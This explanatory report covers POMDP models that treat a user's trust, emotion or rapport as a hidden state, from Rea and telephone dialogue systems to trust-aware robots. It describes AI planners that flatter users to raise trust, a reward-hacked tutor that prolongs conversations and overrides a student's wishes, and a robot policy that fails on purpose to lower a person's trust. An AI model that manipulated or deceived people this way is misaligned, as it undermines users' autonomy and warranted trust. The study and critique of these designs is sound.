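# Modelling user trust and attachment as hidden states in dialogue with AI systems

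## What does it mean to treat a user's trust as a hidden state?

In the theory of decisions under uncertainty, a hidden state is a fact that affects what happens next but that the decision-maker cannot observe. A person's trust in a conversational AI system is one example. It affects whether the person follows advice, returns the next day or confides something private, but the system can judge it only by what the person says and does. What the system says also raises or lowers that trust. One family of formal models therefore treats the system as a planner that must estimate trust, among other quantities, and that chooses each utterance partly for its effect on the person.

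The mathematics of hidden states predates chatbots. Engineers of telephone dialogue systems used it to handle speech recognition errors, and roboticists used it to account for a human partner's trust when planning a robot's actions.

### The decision process and its parts

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes repeated choice using a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to taking an action in a state. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A modeller can account for earlier turns by including whatever still matters from them in the state, but must decide in advance what matters.

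An MDP also assumes that the planner can observe the state, but in conversation it usually cannot. *Planning and Acting under Uncertainty* (Zhang, Cai et al., 2001) therefore models a spoken tour guide to the Forbidden City as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP adds a set of observations and an observation model, which gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić et al., 2013) also includes a discount factor and an initial belief in its definition. The table compares a telephone pizza order with a conversation in which trust is the hidden state.

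| Component | Ordering a pizza by phone | Trust as the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| State | The pizza the caller wants | Whether the user's trust is low or high |
| Action | "What size?" | A compliment, a correction, a recommendation |
| Transition model | Chance that the caller's wish changes after the question (close to zero) | Chance that trust rises or falls after the utterance |
| Observation | The words the speech recogniser returns | The user's reply: thanks, an objection, a confidence |
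| Observation model | Chance of each recognised phrase, given the wish | Chance of each reply, given the level of trust |
| Reward | Points for the right order, a small cost for each extra question | Whatever the designer counts: solved tasks, followed advice, minutes of use |
| Initial belief | How often callers want each size | How far new users tend to trust the system |

Since the planner cannot see the state, it works with a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible states given everything said and done so far. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) applies the idea directly to people, with trust as its example of an internal state that a POMDP can hide. After taking action *a* and receiving observation *o*, the planner turns its old belief *b* into a new belief *b′* by Bayes' rule:

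b′(s′) = [ P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ] ÷ P(o | b, a)

The sum over *s* applies the transition model to the old belief to predict the probability of each state after the utterance but before the reply. The factor in front of the sum weights each probability by how well that state accounts for the reply. Dividing by the overall probability of the reply makes the results add up to one.

Williams, Poupart and Young illustrate the belief update with a pizza order in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Observations for Dialogue Management*. A caller asks for a small pepperoni pizza, the speech recogniser returns those words with a confidence of 0.83, and the probability of "small" rises sharply. Asked about the crust, the caller says "just normal", which the recogniser transcribes as "large normal" with a confidence of 0.35. A system that stores a single value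 for size must now overwrite it or ignore the new evidence, whereas a belief state can raise the probability of "large" slightly without ruling out "small".

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every belief. The optimal policy maximises the expected sum of present and future rewards, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every turn of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten turns away counts for about 0.35 of a reward now. An utterance that brings no immediate reward can still be the best choice if it moves the conversation into a state where later utterances bring more. Finding the optimal policy exactly is infeasible for realistic systems, because even a moderately sized dialogue system has, by Young and colleagues' estimate, over ten billion each of states, actions and observations. A model with two levels of trust and a handful of utterances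 is small enough to work through on paper.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and come from no experiment. A user's trust is either low or high, and the planner begins with a belief of 0.5 in high trust. The system flatters the user. After flattery, high trust stays high with probability 0.95, and low trust becomes high with probability 0.30. The prediction is

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.625.

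The user then discloses something personal. Users with high trust do so with probability 0.6, users with low trust with probability 0.2. The updated belief in high trust is

(0.6 × 0.625) ÷ (0.6 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0.375) = 0.375 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.83.

If the user had disclosed nothing, the same formula would have given 0.25 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.45. Disclosure has a probability of 0.45 and silence 0.55, and the average of the two possible beliefs, weighted by these probabilities, is exactly 0.625. The reply therefore gives the planner information about the user's trust but doesn't raise the estimate on average, so the whole expected increase from 0.5 to 0.625 comes from the flattery.

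The result depends on a modelling choice about whether the observation reflects the state before or after the action. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* makes the observation depend on the state before the action takes effect. Under that assumption, the disclosure is evidence about trust before the compliment, so the planner first revises 0.5 to 0.75 and then applies the transition, which gives about 0.79 instead of 0.83.

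### Goals, trust and preferences

The dialogue POMDPs of the telephone era treated the user's goal as hidden. Young and colleagues split the state into that goal, the user's actual latest utterance, and the dialogue history. They mention the user's emotional state as a possible addition, but most of the systems they review leave it out. The planner in such a model tries to discover the goal by asking, confirming and repeating until its belief is certain enough to act on. In one of the main systems, the goal normally stays constant for the whole conversation. Zhang and colleagues assume that the user's intention stays the same until the system has dealt with the request, and that clarifying questions don't change it. Williams and colleagues allow the goal to change during the conversation. For example, a traveller who hears that there are no direct flights may start to want an indirect one.

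The reward alone does not stop such a planner from steering the caller. If a system is rewarded whenever the delivered pizza matches the caller's wish, it could score well by making every caller want the one pizza the recogniser never mishears. The transition model rules this out because no clarifying question in it can change the wish, so trying to steer the caller would not raise the expected reward.

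*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen et al., 2018) presents the trust-POMDP, a partially observable Markov decision process whose state includes the person's hidden trust alongside the observable world. The robot infers trust from the person's actions and may act to change it to gain more reward later. The reward function stays fixed. Trust affects the robot's reward only through the person's behaviour, so modelling it would not help if the reward did not depend on that behaviour.

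Preferences raise a further difficulty because they are also the standard for judging the outcome. Suppose a user starts out wanting short factual answers and, after a month with a chatty assistant, wants long evening conversations. The month went badly according to the user's preferences in the first week, but well according to their preferences in the last. A dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP) represents this by letting the user's reward function change over time. Better inference does not solve the problem, because a planner that could observe the user's preferences perfectly at every moment would still need a rule for choosing which of them to serve.

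### Trust, reliance, liking, wanting and attachment

People use the word "trust" for several different attitudes and behaviours, and a model that doesn't separate them will represent the wrong thing in its hidden state. For example, an invented user has talked to an assistant every evening for a month. She finds the conversations duller than she did at first, so her liking has fallen, but she opens the app more often, so her wanting has risen. When the service goes down for a day, she misses it and has nobody else she would rather turn to, which is attachment. Her trust is low because she thinks the assistant's advice is often wrong. She still relies on its suggestion about which bus to catch, because checking is a bother.

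The distinction between trust and reliance comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. Reliance is a behaviour. Trust influences it but doesn't determine it, because reliance also depends on factors such as workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching the machine on. In a POMDP, trust therefore belongs in the hidden state and reliance among the observations, and the observation model has to allow for people who rely on a system they distrust.

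People can have a low opinion of an AI assistant and still be persuaded by it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five reasoning questions with an assistant built on GPT-4.5 and told them the right answer after each one. For some students, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in all of the first four conversations. Afterwards, these students rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had adopted its answer on the fifth question. That figure should be discounted somewhat because the fifth question was always one the student felt unsure about, the researchers estimated that an average of 40% would have switched by chance, and the group had fewer than forty members.

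People's dependence on a system can also change without a matching difference in their reported trust. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave people an automated colour-identification aid whose reliability either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%. People's dependence on the aid followed its reliability, but their reported trust did not differ between the two groups. A planner that inferred trust directly from behaviour would have inferred a difference that the participants did not report.

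The distinction between liking and wanting comes from the neuroscience of reward. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe experiments on rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the relevant brain regions. The rats stopped seeking food on their own, yet still made the facial movements of enjoyment when a sweet solution reached their mouths. The reverse happens in drug addiction, where vulnerable people's wanting grows with repeated exposure even if their liking stays level or declines. Chatbots differ greatly from addictive drugs, so the analogy needs its own evidence. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for such evidence in four-week trials and reported a milder separation of the same kind. Their main measure of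 attachment was separation distress, which they approximated by how sad users felt each week when the conversations ended. They also counted reliance as a marker of attachment and asked about it in questionnaires, so "reliance" covers more in their work than in this report, where it means observed behaviour.

### Warranted trust

High trust is warranted only if it matches the system's reliability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds what the system can do "overtrust". *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) adds that the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust. It proposes testing this by making the system better or worse and checking whether the user's trust changes accordingly. Trust that rests on a polished interface fails this test, even if the system happens to be excellent, because it would survive a drop in accuracy.

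The flattery in the worked example shows why both definitions are useful. The compliment raised the expected level of trust without changing the system's accuracy, so the added trust is unwarranted on the causal definition. But if the user had been too suspicious beforehand, the same compliment would have brought trust closer to the system's true reliability. To represent either judgement, a model needs a variable for the system's reliability as well as one for trust. The causal definition also requires some account of what changed the trust.

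### Persistence, observability and a rule for updating

A model of this kind requires assumptions about how long the hidden state lasts, how much of it shows in behaviour, and how people revise it.

How long trust lasts determines whether it is worth building. In the worked example, high trust survives each further compliment with probability 0.95, so it lasts twenty turns on average. At 0.5 it would last two, and a planner would gain little from cultivating it. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) makes a stronger assumption, that the effect of past experience never fades. It describes trust by a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the values between 0 and 1, whose two parameters are running totals of good and bad experience. These totals summarise the whole past, so trust becomes harder to shift in either direction as they grow. With totals of 6 good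 and 2 bad, expected trust is 0.75, and one more bad experience of weight 1 lowers it to 0.67. With totals of 60 and 20, the same experience lowers it only to 0.74.

How well the planner can infer trust depends on how differently trusting and distrusting users behave. The example made disclosure three times as likely under high trust, which is generous. Kirk and colleagues found that people felt comfortable sharing personal information with every version of the study's AI, averaging 68 on a 100-point scale. Versions built to seek a relationship scored only about 2.5 points higher than those built to avoid one. If the probabilities of disclosure under high and low trust were, say, 0.70 and 0.66, the same disclosure would raise the planner's belief in high trust from 0.625 to 0.64 instead of 0.83. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) makes the more general point that conversation records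 contain what users say next but leave their private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved.

The rule for updating trust determines how the planner can influence the user. Under the Beta rule, trust responds only to successes and failures at a task, so a compliment does nothing, and the planner can raise trust only by performing better or choosing tasks at which it will succeed. Under the transition probabilities of the worked example, a compliment is enough. Both rules need checking against how people behave. The Beta rule also assumes that users can tell successes from failures. Jones and colleagues found that participants came to rely more on an accurate assistant than on an inaccurate one only when they learned the right answers along the way. Without that feedback, they adopted the answers of the consistently wrong assistant 48% of the time, against 38% for the consistently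 right one.

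## How have conversational systems represented trust and rapport?

While the telephone systems of the early 2000s tracked what a caller wanted, a group at the MIT Media Lab worked on how people feel about the system they are talking to. In *Relational Agents* (2001), Bickmore and Cassell described Rea, a life-sized animated estate agent on a projection screen that interviews people about the home they are looking for. They chose this job because it normally involves a lot of social conversation. The interview also has to cover money, which strangers don't like to discuss.

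### A score for closeness

Rea's planner keeps a running score of its closeness to the user. It can't raise a topic until the score reaches that topic's minimum, which is higher for finance than for the weather. If the next useful question is about money and the score is too low, the planner makes small talk first. In one sample conversation, Rea complains about the microphone, apologises for its synthetic voice and chats about a sponsors' meeting before asking where the visitor wants to live. Later it remarks that Boston has become more expensive, which raises the closeness score and turns the conversation to prices. Rea then asks what the visitor can afford. When Bickmore and Cassell reduced the weight on closeness, the same planner dropped the small talk and asked about the budget in its second sentence.

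A longer account from 2003, by Cassell and Bickmore, in *Negotiated Collusion*, gives the formulas. Closeness here consists of three scores between 0 and 1. Depth of familiarity depends on the most personal topic discussed so far, and breadth on the share of available topics covered. The third score, solidarity, is the number of remarks Rea has made divided by the number it has in stock. From these scores the planner estimates the "face threat" of each possible remark, a term from politeness theory for the risk of embarrassing or offending the listener. A remark is more threatening if it changes the subject abruptly, if it comes before solidarity has reached a set minimum, or if it is too personal for the familiarity reached so far. The last of these is

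threat from intimacy = max(intimacy of the topic − depth of familiarity, 0).

As an invented example, suppose a question about the user's budget has an intimacy of 0.7. If the conversation has a depth of only 0.1, the threat is 0.6. If further chat raises the depth to 0.4, the threat falls to 0.3.

Rea's planner is a network of possible remarks that pass "activation energy" to one another. Goals send energy to the remarks that would achieve them, and a question that is still too personal passes energy to remarks that would deepen familiarity. Rea therefore takes closeness into account when planning, and can choose a comment about house prices because it makes a later question possible.

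However, none of the three scores depends on what the user thinks. After many small-talk remarks, the system registers only that the person replied, not what they said. Rea calculates closeness by tallying its own output, so the planner always has the exact value, which rises by the same amount whether the visitor is charmed or irritated. The model doesn't include trust, which Cassell and Bickmore treat as a result of familiarity and solidarity and measured afterwards by questionnaire. They also considered a probabilistic planner but decided against it, partly because they thought estimating the probabilities would be extremely subjective.

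Bickmore and Cassell tested the small talk on 18 people, mostly students, who pretended to be looking for a flat in Boston. A hidden operator ran Rea from scripts identical to the planner's output, so errors in speech recognition could not affect the result. One version of Rea asked only the task questions, and the other added small talk. Both then showed a flat whose price was negotiable but 50% more than the person had said they could afford. Participants filled in a standard trust scale and wrote down what they would pay.

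Small talk made almost no difference to introverts' trust. Extroverts trusted the task-only version less than introverts did, and reached the same level only with small talk. Small talk had no significant effect on what people were willing to pay, although Bickmore and Cassell had expected this to increase with trust. Dividing the 18 participants by version and personality left only four or five in each group. Cassell and Bickmore report the same pattern with 31 participants, and add that introverts felt Rea knew them better without the small talk. They also point out that the small-talk version took 48 turns and the task-only version 36, so some of the difference may come from the length of the conversation.

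If the result holds, a single rule for how small talk affects closeness is wrong for many people. Cassell and Bickmore suggest that four or five subtle questions could reveal whether a user will enjoy small talk or hate it. The system would then infer the user's personality.

### Emotion as a hidden factor

Conversational systems began to infer the user's hidden state with the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *A POMDP approach to Affective Dialogue Modeling* (Bui, Poel and colleagues, 2007) adds the user's emotional state to the hidden part of a dialogue model, alongside the user's goal, the user's latest action and a record of whether the user has stated the goal yet. The system receives noisy readings of the action and the emotion.

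Their example is a rescue worker in a damaged tunnel who needs directions from an operations centre. The worker is at one of three locations and is either stressed or not. The system can ask for the location, confirm it, give the route or hand over to a human operator. The model has 61 states, eight actions and ten observations. The system earns 10 points for the right route, loses 10 for the wrong one, and loses 1 for most other steps.

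Stress matters in this model because it makes the worker give wrong answers. A parameter sets how often this happens, from never to 80% of the time, and at 80% the worker acts almost at random. When the planner observes "stressed", it therefore gives less weight to the location it has just heard. If its best guess at the location is right with probability *p*, giving the route scores 20*p* − 10 on average. Ignoring discounting, a confirming question that loses 1 point is then worth asking if it is expected to raise *p* by more than 0.05. When the worker is calm and the line is clear, the expected increase is often too small to justify the question.

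Bui and colleagues compared their POMDP policy with five others over 1,000 simulated dialogues each. Three were handcrafted: ask and then give the route; ask, confirm and give the route; and ask, but confirm only if the worker seems stressed. Of the other two, one selected actions at random and one maximized only the immediate reward. The POMDP policy had the highest average return at all probabilities of stress-induced errors from 0 to 0.8.

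This result is unsurprising because the simulated worker came from the same probability model that the planner had used to compute its policy, so the planner had the exact probability that stress would lead to a mistake. The comparison measures how much worse a sensible rule of thumb does than near-optimal planning when the model is right, but it gives no evidence about real frightened people in tunnels.

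Emotion also matters much less in this model than closeness does in Rea. It changes from turn to turn with a preset probability, and the model assigns it no reward. A worker's emotion affects the planner's expected reward only because calm workers answer more reliably than stressed ones.

### Rapport as a property of the pair

Cassell returned to the problem in 2014 with different co-authors, Zhao and Papangelis. In *Towards a Dyadic Computational Model of Rapport Management for Human-Virtual Agent Interaction*, they note that the early Rea system never assessed how much the user trusted it. Their own subject is rapport, a feeling of connection and closeness between two people. They drew on the social-science literature and on recordings of 12 pairs of students aged 12 to 15 who taught each other algebra over five weeks. Half the pairs were friends and half were strangers.

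In their model, people manage rapport by paying attention to each other, coordinating their behaviour and looking after each other's "face", which here means their wish for others to approve of their identity and qualities. The conversational strategies that achieve this depend on how well the two people know each other.

- Strangers build rapport by praising each other, keeping to general rules of politeness and admitting small failings. One student says "I suck at negative numbers", the other replies "it's okay so do I", and rapport goes up.
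- Friends maintain it by mentioning things they have done together and by breaking the rules of politeness. In one of the recordings a student calls a friend a "silly goose" for writing a two backwards, and the model counts this as an increase.
- People destroy it by falling silent, scoffing at a confidence, attacking without reason or no longer confiding anything themselves. Sudden formality towards a friend also does damage.

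The same utterance can therefore build or damage rapport. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that rudeness was associated with more learning in pairs of friends and less in pairs of strangers. The effect also depends on how the other person responds. If one person confides something and the other confides something similar, the model raises both face and coordination, but if the other responds with an insult, it lowers both. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe rapport as a property of the pair, since a score for the user alone would not predict the effect of an insult. Their model represents each participant's state and view of the other, and updates both after every turn.

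A POMDP could represent this, but its state would have to include how well the two know each other, the expectations they have formed, and what the user believes about the system. It would need many probabilities, because a joke or a compliment could have a different effect for each combination of these. Zhao and colleagues had not yet implemented their model, and a companion paper proposed using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, to find the strategies. All six exchanges they work through end with rapport rising, so their account of how it breaks down rests mostly on the literature.

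### A fixed user to discover

Earlier systems stayed small partly because designers had to write every remark in advance and list every possible reply. Language models removed that requirement, but designers still have to choose the hidden variable. Recent systems differ most in whether that variable can change.

In the model of Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, it can't. Each user has a type, such as a preferred way of learning, which the system has to infer and which stays the same for the whole conversation. Ordinary training gives a reward only at the end of the conversation, which makes it hard for the model to learn that an early question about the user was useful. Wan and colleagues therefore add a reward at every turn for learning about the user:

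extra reward = γ × φ(new belief) − φ(old belief),

where γ is the discount factor and φ scores how good the belief is, for example by the probability it gives to the user's true type. A theorem on reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning, guarantees that an extra reward of this form leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It only makes that policy easier to find.

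The subtraction matters because without it the model can collect more reward by prolonging the conversation. Suppose there are two types and the belief in the right one rises from 0.5 to 0.9 after a good question. If γ is close to 1, the model receives a reward of about 0.4 for that turn and almost nothing for later turns at 0.9. Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding the level of accuracy above chance instead of the change in it. The model then receives 0.4 on every turn until the conversation ends, and it learned to prolong conversations.

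In one study, researchers trained a simulated teacher on simulated students who preferred either listening or hands-on activities, and had another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, judge the results. Training with an extra reward based on the logarithm of accuracy beat ordinary training in 74% of comparisons on how well the lesson suited the student and in 57.5% on conversation quality. Another version of the reward, based on plain accuracy, won 75.25% of comparisons on suitability but only 40.25% on quality.

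Another variant rewarded certainty about the student's type, whether or not the guess was right. The model trained on it did best of all with students who liked hands-on work and worst with the others. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior", in which the policy acts to make the classifier more certain that the student belongs to one particular type. In one example, the student asks for stories and the teacher insists on a hands-on activity. Fixing the user's type in the model removed any reward for changing the student, but a poorly chosen reward still taught the system to override what the student had said.

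Some systems let the user's state change but don't plan over the change. *M2A* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models a personal assistant using a POMDP with a hidden user state that evolves with the conversation. The assistant's belief about that state is a memory bank of facts and preferences, such as the name of the user's dog. In the paper's examples, the user's state changes when the user mentions that name or corrects an earlier preference, but these seem to change what the system knows more than they change the person. The POMDP is defined without a reward function, so it gives no grounds for preferring one future user state to another.

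### A user whom replies change

*Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents PUMA, a general framework for personalised dialogue, and tests it on motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. In this test, the hidden state is the client's readiness to change, which has three stages: not considering change, considering it and preparing for it. The state does not include trust, though other researchers have trained emotional-support models on simulated users with explicit trust scores.

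PUMA runs in a loop based on the free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience in which an organism perceives and acts to keep its observations unsurprising.

1. The system takes its last belief about the client's stage and its own last action, and predicts the stage the client is in now.
2. It reads what the client has said and revises the belief, using an approximation to Bayes' rule.
3. It compares the reply with what it expected and adjusts its world model, which consists of a transition model and an observation model.
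4. For each action it might take, it predicts the client's next stage and next reply, and gives the action a score. It chooses the action with the lowest score.
5. It looks up relevant facts in memory and writes a reply that carries out the action. The client answers, and the loop starts again.

The score in the fourth step is the expected free energy of an action *a*:

G(a) = expected uncertainty about the client's stage after the next reply + expected value of −log(preference for that reply).

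Luo and colleagues get the last term by replacing the probability of an observation with a distribution over the observations the designer would like to see. A desired reply then counts as unsurprising, so a system that avoids surprise will choose actions that make that reply more likely. The score covers only the next turn, so PUMA is closer to the shortsighted planner that Bui and colleagues used for comparison than to an optimal POMDP policy, although its preferences can partly make up for the short horizon.

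The shortened form of the other term can reward a system for making a person predictable as well as for understanding them. The full derivation credits an action for information, measured as the uncertainty before the reply minus the uncertainty after it. Luo and colleagues drop the "before" part on the assumption that it hardly differs between actions. For example, a question might leave two possible stages equally likely until the client's answer identifies the stage with 90% confidence. The answer would reduce the uncertainty from 0.69 to about 0.33 in natural-log units. A persuasive remark might instead be 95% certain to put the client in one particular stage, whatever they reply. The reply would give no information, but the remaining uncertainty would be only 0.20, so the remark would score better than the question on this term. How often this matters depends on how much the uncertainty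 before the reply differs between real actions.

The benchmark results are strong. Luo and colleagues tested PUMA and five other counselling systems, using two small language models as the engine, with simulated clients who all started out not considering change.

| | Clients who reached preparation | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| PUMA with Qwen3-8B | 75.9% | 12.2 |
| Best rival with Qwen3-8B | 52.0% | 13.1 |
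| PUMA with Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 10.7 |
| Best rival with Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0% | 11.9 |

Removing the prior belief, the world model's input to the planner or the free-energy score each reduced the first figure to 62.1%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 29 clients. If so, the drop represents only four clients, and the experiment can't show which component matters most. In recorded counselling sessions, PUMA identified the client's current stage correctly in 68.9% of turns, slightly more than the 66.7% achieved with a single long prompt. PUMA predicted the next stage correctly 71.7% of the time.

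The simulated client is a language model with a hidden readiness score. The score rises when the counsellor touches on one of the beliefs, motivations or acceptable plans in the client's profile, and when it is high enough the client moves to the next stage. PUMA covered 62.4% of these triggers with Qwen3-8B, against 34.0% for the best rival. The simulation makes the task easier in one respect, since real clients may not have triggers that work so dependably. The language model that judged counselling quality gave PUMA 4.37 out of 5 and the human reference replies 3.85. PUMA's replies may have been better than the human ones, or the judge may be unreliable.

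### Whose purpose the state serves

Each of these designs models the user to achieve something the designer considers good for the user, such as a suitable flat, a way out of the tunnel, a better algebra lesson or a healthier habit. That assumption is mostly fair, but it means that the question of whether to change the user's state hardly comes up in the mathematics. Zhao and colleagues find it hard to imagine why an agent would want to challenge rapport, and they include its destruction so that a system can notice and repair the damage. They don't discuss whether a system could have too much rapport with a user.

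PUMA is the harder case because its clients start out not considering change and the designer sets the preference distribution. Counsellors have long thought about this problem, and one of the quality scores Luo and colleagues use in their evaluation measures whether the counsellor treats the choice as the client's own. But the formula that selects PUMA's actions has no separate term for this.

On the last page of their discussion, Cassell and Bickmore ask when an agent should try to manipulate its relationship with the user and which techniques it should be allowed to use. They want answers before such systems become widespread. They also think users should know which cues a system detects, so that users can hide what they would hide from a person. Rea's planner has no variable that would let these concerns affect its choices. It also doesn't represent whether the flat is good value, so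 it would make the same small talk to an extrovert whether the flat was a bargain or, as in the experiment, 50% over budget.

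## What does a planner do when it can reason about a person's trust?

Roboticists have built planners with a hidden trust variable, fitted them to data and tested them on people. None of the dialogue systems described so far had gone through this whole process. The fullest example is the trust-POMDP, for which Chen and colleagues learned from data how trust changes and how it affects behaviour, then tested the resulting planner on 221 people.

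### Clearing a table

A robot arm and a person clear three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either stays put or moves the object themselves. The team scores points as follows.

| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

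The planner can see which objects are still on the table but not the person's trust, which the model represents as a whole number from 1 to 7. The person's next decision could depend on everything that has happened so far, but the model replaces that history with the trust score. Two people with the same score therefore behave alike in the model, however they arrived at it.

To estimate how trust changes, the researchers showed 222 online participants videos of the robot reaching for objects. The participants chose whether to step in, watched the outcome and answered four questions about their trust. In one round of data collection the robot always succeeded, and in another it often failed. The resulting transition model gives the average next level of trust after an outcome *e*, such as a dropped can:

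average next trust = αₑ × present trust + βₑ,

with random variation around this average and separate values of α and β for each outcome. Trust rose after successes, fell after failures, and stayed level or slipped a little when the person stepped in. A failure cost more trust when trust was high.

A second rule links trust to the decision to step in. Trust sets the person's own estimate *b* of the chance that the robot will succeed with a given object. The person then weighs the possible gain against the possible loss:

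P(stay put) = S(b × points for success + (1 − b) × points for failure),

where S(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. For the wine glass, someone who gives the robot an even chance expects to lose 3 points, and the formula gives a 5% chance that they stay put. At *b* = 0.9 they expect to gain 1.8 points and stay put 86% of the time. A bottle can't lose the team any points, so even a very distrustful person lets the robot take it at least half the time.

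This rule fitted people's choices only slightly better than one in which *b* never changes (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4), even though it has at least three more parameters. The experiments with the planner are better evidence that trust is worth modelling.

Chen and colleagues computed the policy with SARSOP, an approximate algorithm that concentrates on the beliefs a good policy is likely to reach. Under this policy, the robot moves the bottles first, then the can, and the glass last. They compared it with a "myopic" robot that ignores trust and goes for the most valuable object first. Participants still filled in the trust questionnaire, but neither robot had access to the answers.

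In the online test, with about a hundred people per robot, participants stepped in 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass when they worked with the trust-aware robot. With a real robot arm and ten people per robot, nobody stepped in on the can, and interventions on the glass fell by 71%. Team scores were significantly higher in both tests. The robot never failed in either test, so each intervention meant the team earned fewer points.

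Average trust, however, did not differ significantly between the two robots. An early success raises trust more than a late one, and the myopic robot began with its most impressive feat. People who let it take the glass came to trust it much more, which offset the effect of more frequent interventions by others. The trust-aware robot did better because it reached for the glass when trust was highest.

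### Failing on purpose

The best plan changes if the robot drops the wine glass nine times out of ten. Letting it try is then worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, against 0 if the person steps in, so the team does best when the person doesn't trust the robot with the glass. Under the computed policy, the robot reaches for the glass first, when people are most likely to stop it.

Chen and colleagues then allowed the planner to fail deliberately with any object, and cut the value of a bottle to 0.3 points. The new policy starts with the can to test the person's trust. If the person intervenes, their trust is already low, and the robot can safely reach for the glass. If they don't, their trust is probably high, so the robot drops the bottles on purpose to lower it and reaches for the glass last, when the person is likely to intervene.

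Deliberately dropping three bottles loses at most 0.9 points, which is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of the robot attempting the glass by about 12 percentage points. At the original value of 1 point per bottle, the reduction would have to be 38 percentage points, so the result depends a good deal on the lower bottle value.

A planner that maximises trust also starts with the glass, because people are most likely to step in at the beginning, which prevents a failure that would lower trust. If the robot does fail, an early failure lowers trust less than a late one. But this planner never sacrifices trust to protect the glass, since a broken glass affects its objective only by lowering trust. Over 10,000 simulated runs of each policy, the trust-maximising planner averaged −1.65 points and the score-maximising planner −1.36. The difference is about the value of one bottle, but it is in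 the expected direction, since more trust makes the team do worse when the robot isn't reliable enough to warrant it.

The comparison comes entirely from the learned model, and nobody has seen this robot drop a bottle on purpose. The model also assumes people don't expect the robot to deceive them. Someone who noticed the failures were deliberate might react quite differently from the participants who supplied the data, and might well stop trusting the robot with anything.

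There is an obvious alternative, which is to tell the person. Chen and colleagues point out that human teammates would use language here and that their arm can't speak. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, gave their robot a gesture instead. Their participants filled shopping lists together with a robot that couldn't pick up small sweets, and the robot could hover its hand over the sweets to show this. The planner kept an estimate of what the person believed about each of the robot's abilities, and it earned a reward for how well that belief matched the truth. With two possible outcomes, the match is

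min(p, q) + min(1 − p, 1 − q),

where *p* is the success rate the person expects and *q* the true one. If the person thinks the robot will manage the sweets 70% of the time and it never does, the match is 0.3. A gesture that lowers the expectation to 20% raises it to 0.8.

The researchers analysed data from 24 of the 28 participants. Those who worked with the calibrating robot scored higher over the last three of five rounds and ended up trusting it more. The comparison robot lacked both the calibration reward and the model of who could do what, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Still, the calibration reward is designed to encourage warranted trust rather than trust as such. It requires an accurate estimate of the robot's ability at each task, which was easy to get here because the experimenters had fixed those abilities in advance.

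### Where trust settles

The Beta model mentioned earlier comes from Guo and Yang (2020), *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. It keeps running totals of good experience (α) and bad experience (β), and expected trust is α ÷ (α + β). Each success adds wˢ to α, and each failure adds wᶠ to β. For most people in their data, wᶠ was larger than wˢ, which fits the common finding that failures affect trust more than successes do.

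The unequal weights have a consequence for calibration. If the robot succeeds a fraction *r* of the time, trust eventually settles at

r × wˢ ÷ (r × wˢ + (1 − r) × wᶠ).

With a weight of 10 for successes and 20 for failures, trust in a robot that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.82, and trust in one that is right 70% of the time settles at 0.54. Experience alone therefore leaves people trusting the robot less than its success rate justifies, however long they work with it. To close this gap, a planner would have to do something other than perform its task.

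Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had supervised four simulated drones through 100 trials and rated their trust after each one. For each person, they set the starting point from the other 38, then fitted the weights to that person's own ratings. The typical prediction error was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most people adjusted their trust much as the model predicts, but some people's trust swung back and forth, and some hardly trusted the drones at all.

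### Users who do the opposite

A planner's best action depends on how a person's trust changes and on how the person acts when trust is low. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang) compares two possible responses to low trust in a simulated search of 15 sites. At each site, the robot scans for threats and advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear. Wearing the gear takes extra time, but a person who meets a threat without it loses health.

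Both simulated users follow the robot's advice with a probability equal to their trust. When they don't follow it, the "disuse" user ignores the robot and decides from a rough intelligence report received before the mission, while the "reverse psychology" user does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

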